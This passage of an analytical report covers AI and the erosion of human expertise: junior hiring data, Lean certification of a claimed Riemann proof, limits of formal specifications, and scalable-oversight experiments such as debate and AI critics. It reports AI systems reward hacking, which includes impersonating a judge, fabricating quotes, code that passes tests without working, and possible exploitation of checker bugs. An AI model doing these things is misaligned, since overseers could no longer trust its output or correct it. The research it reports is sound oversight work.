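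If AI caused the drop in hiring, these records support the first step of the Missing Junior Loop, in which fewer juniors get the practice that would make them experts. They don't directly measure the second step. People who don't get junior analyst jobs may learn the same skills elsewhere, and new hires may learn much less than their predecessors because AI does the analysis. The records also provide little evidence of deskilling, since experienced people in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs.

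AI may not be the main cause of young workers' slower employment growth in occupations exposed to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cut the gap to about 9 points. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is especially good at using the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

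Remote work is another possible explanation. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior office hiring in France to jobs that people can do from home also being easier to automate. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in American data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. The same adjustment made little difference in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link, so they attribute the disagreement mainly to the different data.

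The timing gives some support to AI as a cause. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, but by late 2022 they had returned to about their earlier position relative to other occupations. Their share of young workers' jobs then kept falling for more than three years, which is hard to explain as the end of a temporary boom.

### Are the exposed jobs more checkable?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating "the checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring juniors. But they didn't measure checkability. Their main measure of exposure to AI is based on GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each task.

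A few results from surveys, usage data and hiring records fit the suggestion that AI erodes skill fastest where answers can be checked. Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks are more exposed to AI than therapists and lawyers, even though much of a lawyer's work is text. Employment of young workers fell most where people used Claude to do tasks for them, and held up better where people used it as a collaborator. Anthropic's engineers are more willing to hand over a task completely when they can check the result, and other workers may be too.

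But the decline was essentially unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, so it is not mainly about programmers, whose work is among the most checkable. They also found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Codified knowledge is not the same as checkability, since competent lawyers can disagree for years about how to apply the law's many written rules. The link with codified knowledge also stopped being statistically significant once they accounted for education.

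*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to separating doing from checking. Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, an American catalogue of what each occupation involves, for execution. Tasks that produce something, such as writing code, scored high, while those that judge something, such as auditing accounts, scored low. As a check, four people independently scored 200 of the statements. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with their average, although the four often disagreed.

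Employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations with more execution. Between 2022 and 2025, an occupation whose execution score was 10 points higher (out of 100) grew about 1.4 percentage points less per year. But the gap was also about 1.4 points between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and about 0.9 between 2012 and 2016. Gan found no clear break after 2022. Most of the difference was between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and management, so it probably reflects a longer-term shift away from some kinds of office work. Gan also found no sign that execution-heavy work had particularly hurt young people's employment, but that test didn't cover hiring, where the payroll data show the change.

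Execution is also different from checkability. Programmers, mathematicians and floral designers all score high for execution, but there is no agreed test of quality in floral design. Proofreaders and underwriters both do evaluative work, but a proofreader's corrections are easy to check, while an underwriter's decision may take years to prove wrong. Researchers could test the question more directly by scoring every task for verifiability, as *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* does, and then comparing youth hiring in jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in checkability.

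### More work to check, and later fewer people to check it

Supervision could suffer long before anyone loses a skill, simply because AI produces more work than people can check. Gan gives a formula for the share of work that gets checked when there are too few human checkers:

share checked = m + (1 − m) · V / (κG)

- m is the share of checking that machines can do, however much work there is.
- V is the available human checking capacity.
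- κ is how much of that capacity each piece of work needs.
- G is the number of pieces of work.

When Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the number of code changes accepted per engineer per day rose by 67%. Suppose a company had just enough reviewers to check everything before such a rise, and hired no more. Those reviewers could then do only 60% of the checking that people needed to do (1 divided by 1.67). If machines did 20% of all checking, the total share checked would fall from 100% to 68%. If machines did 90%, it would fall only to 96%. Highly checkable work therefore loses much less checking when AI output rises, provided that the machine checks cover what matters.

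Scientific peer review, where people do most of the checking, illustrates what such pressure might look like. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But Gan reports that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers are less confident in them. This may be because reviewers are overstretched or the conference has had to recruit less experienced ones.

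A shortage of experts caused by reduced hiring would take much longer to appear. In Gan's model, if the number of people entering a profession stays 11% lower, the number of senior people eventually falls by 11%. The decline starts only when the first smaller cohort reaches seniority. If 3.3% of senior people leave each year, half of the decline happens within about 21 years of that point.

That calculation covers only the number of experts. Their average skill would fall only if the juniors who did get hired had also learned less from their work. Hiring records can give early warning of a shortage of experts, but detecting a decline in their skill would require testing people without AI.

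## Formal proofs and software tests: what people still have to judge

A shortage of experts would matter much less if machines did all the checking. Mathematics has come closest to this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and source code in Lean, with no paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct a day later.

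### How Lean checks a proof

To use Lean, someone first writes the statement they want to prove. Its definitions mostly come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A person or an AI then writes a proof, and Lean expands it into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. For example, one rule lets it accept B if it has a proof of A and a proof that A implies B. If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

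The author's skill and honesty therefore don't matter. Human readers miss false steps, particularly small ones. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

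The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI would exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. People usually guard against it by running the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem.

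### What the kernel can't check

The kernel can check that a proof proves a statement, but not that the statement is what its author meant. Xena's example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The attempted statement is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

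A mistake in formalizing a statement is fairly harmless if it makes the statement false, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make the statement easier to prove than the intended one, so the kernel will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

Someone who knows Lean and mathematics can usually spot a misstatement in two lines of code, but a statement can depend on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The relevant definitions take up around 5,600 lines, mostly outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

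Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because if a definition were wrong, the list would probably lack a group it should contain, and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't cover a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

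Xena counts 290 results in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees only that a paper has Lean code could easily be misled.

### Who checked the Riemann proof

In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification rests on four questions, which required quite different expertise.

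| Question | Who or what answered it | Expertise involved |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts who vetted the statement in Mathlib | Number theory and Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people with large computers | Running very large programs |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent comparison programs | Writing such programs |
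| Does every step follow? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers | Logic and software engineering |

Only the first question needed number theory, and specialists had already dealt with it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports a formal statement of the hypothesis, written as part of a project to define the relevant functions in Mathlib. They wrote it before any proof existed, so they had no reason to make the statement easier to prove.

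Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and collected other people's. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1.48 million declarations the theorems rely on. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the check, and Claude also found the proof. But the scripts are public, and other people who ran the checks on their own machines got the same result.

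On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, again with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Its theorem statements are identical to the originals, so nobody had to vet them again. As part of Rubinstein's check of the compact edition, six kernels accepted it in a run of about five hours.

Even if every number theorist had lost the ability to prove theorems in October, the certification would have been much the same, as long as a few could still read the statement. This is the clearest case in which people could lose the skill to do the work and still supervise it almost as well.

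### Certified but not yet understood

Certification establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but does little to explain why. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains the missing arguments, but turning them into mathematics that people can follow takes skill that the certification didn't require.

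How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. Hales values its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a proof no human has followed is no worse than any other, and perhaps better. Lean can also help people with their own research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using it to improve papers and gives instructions for mathematicians with access to a leading AI model.

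In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but "deeply concerned" by calls to translate all of mathematics into formal code as fast as possible. They expect a careless effort to do lasting damage. They worry about the library rather than the kernel. A bad definition in a library can affect everything people later build on it, and the kernel won't detect the problem.

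The people who can judge such definitions presumably learned a lot by translating proofs into formal code themselves. This work used to be slow. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem, responded with a post titled *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026).

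This could lead to never-skilling among the next generation of mathematicians, who may never have to learn why one definition works and another fails without an obvious error. A contributor to zkSecurity's research blog with about ten years' experience in program verification can read Lean proofs "to some extent" but suspects the skill is becoming obsolete. That may well be true of reading proofs, but it would be a mistake to lose the ability to read *statements* too, and students could find that hard to learn if they never learn to read proofs. The undergraduates in the proof-checking research mentioned earlier relied on format and apparent authority, and a statement that compiles in Lean has both.

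### A sorting function that returns nothing

Most software has no agreed one-line statement of what it should do. Even when such a statement seems to exist, people can easily leave something out of it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers and a formal proof that it works. The programmer writes the specification "the output must be in ascending order". The AI supplies a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification, and the proof checker accepts the proof.

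The programmer could fix the specification one step at a time.

| What the specification demands | A wrong function that still satisfies it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Always returns an empty list | Nothing |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also, exactly the same set of values as the input | Repeats the wrong values | 1, 1, 3 |
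| Ascending order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | None | 1, 3, 3 |

The last specification fully determines the output of a function that sorts numbers. If the function sorts customers by surname, though, the specification leaves open which of two customers called Smith comes first, and another part of the program might depend on their order. The specification also doesn't limit how long the sorting takes.

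An ordinary test, such as giving the function 3, 1, 3 and expecting 1, 3, 3, would have caught the empty list at once. But that test covers only one list, and a function that stores the right answers to the tested lists would pass every test. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains the contrast in terms of logic, where a proof establishes a claim about all cases and a test shows something about particular ones. A proof therefore covers every input, but it can leave out a whole property that a single example would have revealed, so it is sensible to use both.

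A programmer can notice that the numbers have disappeared without knowing a sorting algorithm. In this example, they could entirely lose the ability to write the program and still supervise well. They would still need the habit of imagining a bad program that satisfies the rules, which seems closer to debugging than to writing one.

### Code that passes its tests

The gap between passing tests and being acceptable can be large in real software. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, examined AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score fixes for real issues in open-source software. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, including 265 that had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

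They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68. Even then, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the AI scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. If the true rate were 55%, about the lowest plausible value, the gap would shrink to around 16 points.

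Much of this gap comes from poor code quality rather than wrong answers. Maintainers rejected many changes for faults such as ignoring the project's conventions, which competent people can disagree about. But they rejected others because the change broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on a much larger share of problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged that many more of its passing changes didn't work. So models can pass tests without solving the task. METR's results don't show that the models were aiming at the tests rather than the problem, but training that rewards passing tests doesn't favor a change that solves the problem over one that only passes.

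The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old, and later models may do better. METR also gave the AI only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, which a human contributor would have. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI analyzed coding benchmarks and found that some tests were written for one particular change, so they can reject other valid solutions. METR found only one such case in the 27 problems it checked for this.

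The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves and knew that nearly all the changes had passed them, so they had to find the remaining faults by reading. People would need to keep this skill, which overlaps with debugging, where programmers who had learned a new library with AI showed the largest loss. The maintainers also had an advantage that many supervisors of AI lack, because the human-written solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, few enough for a maintainer to read properly.

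### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proofs can cover far more inputs than tests, and AI has made them much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a statement about every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote a proof of it for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

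EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't rule out other bugs, and they assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

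"It never crashes" is a weak specification in the same way as "the output is in order". A library for reading documents could lose every second paragraph without ever crashing. The project was still very useful, because Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Reusing the fuzz tests also spared people most of the work of writing specifications, but the proofs then mostly covered what the test writers had thought to look for.

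A project on xv6, a small operating system, shows the same limit more clearly. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents proved that the system's core never crashes and that a few programs run correctly on it. The proofs don't yet establish that one program can't read another's data, or that every program keeps making progress, so a system that froze for ever could still satisfy the no-crash property. The researchers didn't have to inspect the proofs, but they had to trust their model of the processor, and they found a bug in that model during the project.

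### Noticing what a specification leaves out

These projects leave people much less to judge, though sometimes still a lot. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of proof to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal. People still have to trust the specifications and processor model the proofs rest on, which run to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. But 26,000 lines is more than the weekly output of the programmer whose code nobody could read carefully, and a mistake in any of them might undermine the proofs.

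People who do this work find the trusted part, the definitions and theorem statements, the hardest. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes writing them as the main human bottleneck, harder than the proofs, because people had to audit every line and Claude's definitions were hard to read. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise think that easily produced proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this being difficult. But Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, divided the work in the same way. Over five weeks, one researcher directed AI agents that built a verified compiler and processor. The researcher concentrated on statements, designs and decisions, and no human reviewed the proofs.

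Experts can misjudge what a proof covers. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, reports that the formal verification of a virtual processor's components had known limitations, as well as gaps that were discovered only later. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a formally verified library that produced wrong outputs because of a bug in a lower layer of code. A week later, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan stressed the need to be precise about such guarantees, and wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the company was revising its documentation to reflect them more clearly. In both cases the proof checker may have worked correctly, but somebody still had to ask what the proofs didn't cover.

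The harm from lost skill depends mainly on how completely the task is specified. It would be slight for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where specialists have already agreed on the statement to be proved. For most software, nobody has written down everything the program should do, and an expert has to notice what is missing. Both kinds of work count as highly checkable, so even if skill does erode fastest in checkable work, the damage to human supervision could range from almost nothing to severe.

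AI may be able to take over some of the work of noticing bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The simplest method worked best. A person may still have to decide which implicit rules the program is meant to follow. If a shop's website lets a customer use a discount code twice, for example, an AI can point this out, but only someone who knows the business can tell whether the shop meant to allow it.

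It is less clear whether people can keep the skill of spotting omissions once they stop writing code and proofs. The sorting example suggests that they sometimes can. But recognising that a security proof leaves out one way of attacking a messaging app probably takes much more knowledge, which people may acquire mainly by building and breaking such systems. Researchers could test this by deleting one requirement from each of several good specifications, then checking whether people who still write code and proofs find more of the omissions than people who stopped years ago.

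## Experiments on supervising AI with AI's help

People who can no longer find a missing requirement themselves might still recognise one if an AI points it out. Scalable oversight methods rely on this, using AI to replace a judgement that is too hard for a person with one or more easier ones. The skills people need for the easier judgements depend on the method.

### What each method asks of people

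Suppose an AI writes a 300-page safety analysis of a chemical plant. One way to supervise it is to split the question of whether the analysis is sound into smaller questions, such as whether a particular valve can withstand the pressure. If a smaller question is still too hard, an AI splits it again, until a person can check each answer. An AI then combines the answers. The person has to judge each answer correctly, and someone has to notice if the questions leave out a valve.

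Mistakes on the small questions can matter a lot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who checks one AI's claims over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. If both rates are 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 20% of the time, and three independent checks at most 0.8%. If the person's error rate rises to 40%, the limits become 50% and 12.5%. Real checks are rarely independent. For example, someone who doesn't understand pressure ratings will probably get every question about them wrong.

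In another method, an AI critic lists suspected faults and the passage where each one appears. The person then has to decide which faults are real instead of finding them, though the critic may miss some.

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a judge picks an answer. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge has to follow the arguments and tell sound ones from those that are merely convincing. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

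### Sandwiching

Testing these methods requires someone who knows the right answers. In a sandwiching experiment, a design proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2021, the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from an AI trained on both good research and nonsense. They can't ask a doctor or look anything up. When they are satisfied with the advice, doctors score it. If it is poor, the researchers improve the method and try again. They want a method reliable enough to use where there are no experts to score the answers.

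In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version with answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with an AI while answering 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a 5,000-word story that they could consult for only five minutes. They answered another 100 without the AI.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
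|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants did better with the AI partly because they learned to ask it about each possible answer separately, restart the conversation in between, and distrust its arithmetic. But unlike real supervisors, they saw the correct answer after every question. They could also be overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote implied 99% confidence, they were right 81% of the time.

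These averages cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the reading, both without AI and both above the average of the others with AI. This is only two people, and the researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but being good at the task seems to have helped more than having AI.

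### Debate in 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result for debate. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
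|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The human judges did almost as well as people who had read the story, but the researchers had selected them, keeping 21 of 30 people based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. The program that checked quotes also mattered because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, without it a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

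Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine 128-question tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, using only AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak comparison because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judges lacked an article that the debaters could read, debate usually helped, but every judge did better when given the article. Debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone when they had the same information as the debaters.

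In a more realistic variant, an AI chose which answer to defend. Under consultancy, where the AI argued alone, the judges were as convinced by its wrong answers as by its correct ones. When an opponent argued against it, they noticed its wrong answers much more often, though they accepted its correct answers slightly less often.

### OpenAI's critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, then compared the critic's reviews with those of other contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's reviews to the contractors'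 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working from its reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. So the contractors helped mostly by rejecting false alarms, which takes knowledge of the code. They sometimes lacked that knowledge, for example when the code used a Python library they didn't know.

### Newer experiments

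Later research has begun to explain why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming and logic puzzles, another copy of the same model criticise its solutions, and a weaker model judge them. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often when there was a critic. One critique was about as useful as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the judges that checked less when they had a critic behaved much like the complacent pilots in the flight simulator.

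People can benefit from debate as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate on the question they had to answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no clear difference.

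This shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges were still not much more accurate than a coin flip. The percentages match 38 and 53 people out of 92, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the debate runs from about 47% to 68%. Groups did better, rising from 46% to 65% accuracy when several people read the debate and voted, with confident votes given more weight. Discussing the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

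Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers planted no beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. These models are weak only compared with the debaters, since even Gemma began far ahead of the people.

Two AIs can also work together to resolve a disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult questions where two AIs disagreed and exactly one was right. The AIs looked for the source of the disagreement and could change their answers before a weaker AI judge gave its own. The judges were right 62% of the time, compared with 49% after a debate and 57% after reading the two AIs' separate arguments. But the better AI in each pair had been right about 65% of the time before any discussion.

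### Training with a debate

The experiments so far used debate to judge finished answers. Developers also want to use it in training, where the AI being supervised gets many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won.

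Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It increasingly used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers included such comments. The judge's replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge itself never changed.

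In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and was rewarded more when the judge rejected them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because it had learned to win almost every time by writing more.

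### If human judges get worse

None of these experiments follows human judges as they lose a skill, so the closest evidence is a comparison of judges of different ability. Debate usually helps better judges more. In the story experiment, the most capable of three AI judges was the most accurate however persuasive the debaters were. In the nine-task study by Kenton and colleagues, the weakest judge gained nothing from debate when it lacked the article, and it did worse with a debate than alone when it had the same information as the debaters.

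Lacking information is also different from lacking skill. The people who judged debates about stories they hadn't read could read well but lacked facts, which the debaters supplied as verified quotes. A programmer who has lost the skill to review code can see all of the code but is less able to understand it. This is closer to the tasks in which the AI judges already had all the information, where debate helped little or not at all. The human judges' 88% accuracy in the story experiment is therefore probably a poor guide to how well debate would make up for lost skill.

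More help from AI may partly make up for a weaker judge. In the training experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge faster. Letting the solver answer the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The AIs' arguments were less encouraging, since the critic often made up quotes and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations.

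In one comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the cooperative method beat debate by about 6 percentage points with the weakest judges, while debate was about 3 or 4 points better with stronger ones. An organisation whose reviewers are losing skill might therefore do better with a method that requires less skill, though it would then rely more on the AIs.

A small AI model is an imperfect stand-in for a person who is out of practice, because the person may still sense that something is wrong or know whom to ask. The debaters are also improving. Critics helped only in the most capable of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, so current models may be more useful than the older ones in most of these studies.

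### Why the tests need known answers

Almost all of these tests use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the method had worked. If a judge picks one of two business strategies after a debate, researchers can record which argument persuaded the judge but not whether the choice was right. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics for this reason, hiding the answers from the judge and using them only to measure its mistakes. In their view, the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to work without such answers.

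OpenAI's planted bugs served the same purpose. Contractors agreed more about the quality of a review when they could compare it with a description of a known bug. But the planted bugs tended to be more severe and harder to find than ChatGPT's own, so doing well at finding them may not carry over to ordinary errors.

McAleese and colleagues also tested their critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, people who saw its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The critic probably found real faults, but without an answer key it is hard to tell how often its criticism led people to see faults that weren't there.

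Experts are still needed to write the answer key, plant realistic errors or score the final result, even if non-experts do the daily supervision. Existing answer keys aren't enough, because their questions become too easy and don't cover new kinds of work.

When a program can check the answers, as in competition mathematics, researchers can keep testing oversight methods with relatively little expert help. In medicine or law, a shortage of experts would make it harder both to supervise AI and to find out whether the supervision works. This is a reason to worry more about losing expertise in work that is harder to check, even if skills erode faster where answers can be checked.

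### Could AI help make lost skill harmless?

The most optimistic view is that people won't need their old skills because AI will do the difficult part of checking better than they did. In 2024, OpenAI's critic model caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers. If a reviewer working with a good critic catches more bugs than before, the software is safer even if the reviewer's unaided skill has fallen by half.

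The cooperative method seems to go furthest in this direction. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the answer the AIs had agreed on in 605 of 607 cases, so its own ability made almost no difference. But it also accepted their wrong answers. The reported accuracies imply that one pair of AIs agreed on a wrong answer to about 40% of the questions, and the other pair to about 30%, although one AI in each pair had started with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". They also assume that the AIs are generally honest. A judge who nearly always accepts what the AIs agree on is no longer usefully supervising them, so this result supports trusting good AIs more than it supports supervision by unskilled people.

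Lost skill is therefore least harmful when the AI checker is better than the person, the work contains ordinary mistakes, and the checker makes different mistakes from the AI it checks.

### When the worker and the checker share errors

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, 50 of them faulty, and a second AI checks them all. If the checker misses 10% of the faults, it flags 45 and lets 5 through. If it shares many of the first AI's blind spots and misses 60%, it flags 20 and lets 30 through. A manager who looks only at the flags might conclude that the first AI had improved. People with enough skill could discover the problem by examining a random sample of the approved work, but people without it would probably approve the faulty pieces too.

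It is hard to tell from the oversight experiments how often AIs share errors. The cooperative study left out questions that both AIs got wrong at the start, which is where shared errors would show up. In the programming and logic experiment, the critics were copies of the model they criticised, but in the three successful pairings they still reduced the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Copies of a model can therefore catch some of one another's mistakes, but the result doesn't show how many they both miss.

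Using different models may help. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss a debate in groups of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed-model groups from 58% to 64%. Single-model groups got slightly worse, but that change could be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because the researchers had planted the false beliefs.

### When careless approval becomes training data

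Mitchell and colleagues worry that supervision could fail in a different way. A tired overseer might approve an agent's plan because the summary sounds confident. If the developer trains on that approval as a sign of success, the agent may learn to write plans that are smoother and easier to skim. Overseers then have even less reason to look closely, and their later approvals carry less information. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely inspect.

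The training experiment with an AI judge provides some evidence for part of this loop. The solver's answers became more persuasive and less accurate, and the judge's checks became more superficial. But the judge couldn't lose skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would. Adding a critic slowed or prevented the decline, which suggests a partial remedy. AI help could weaken the loop as well as strengthen it.

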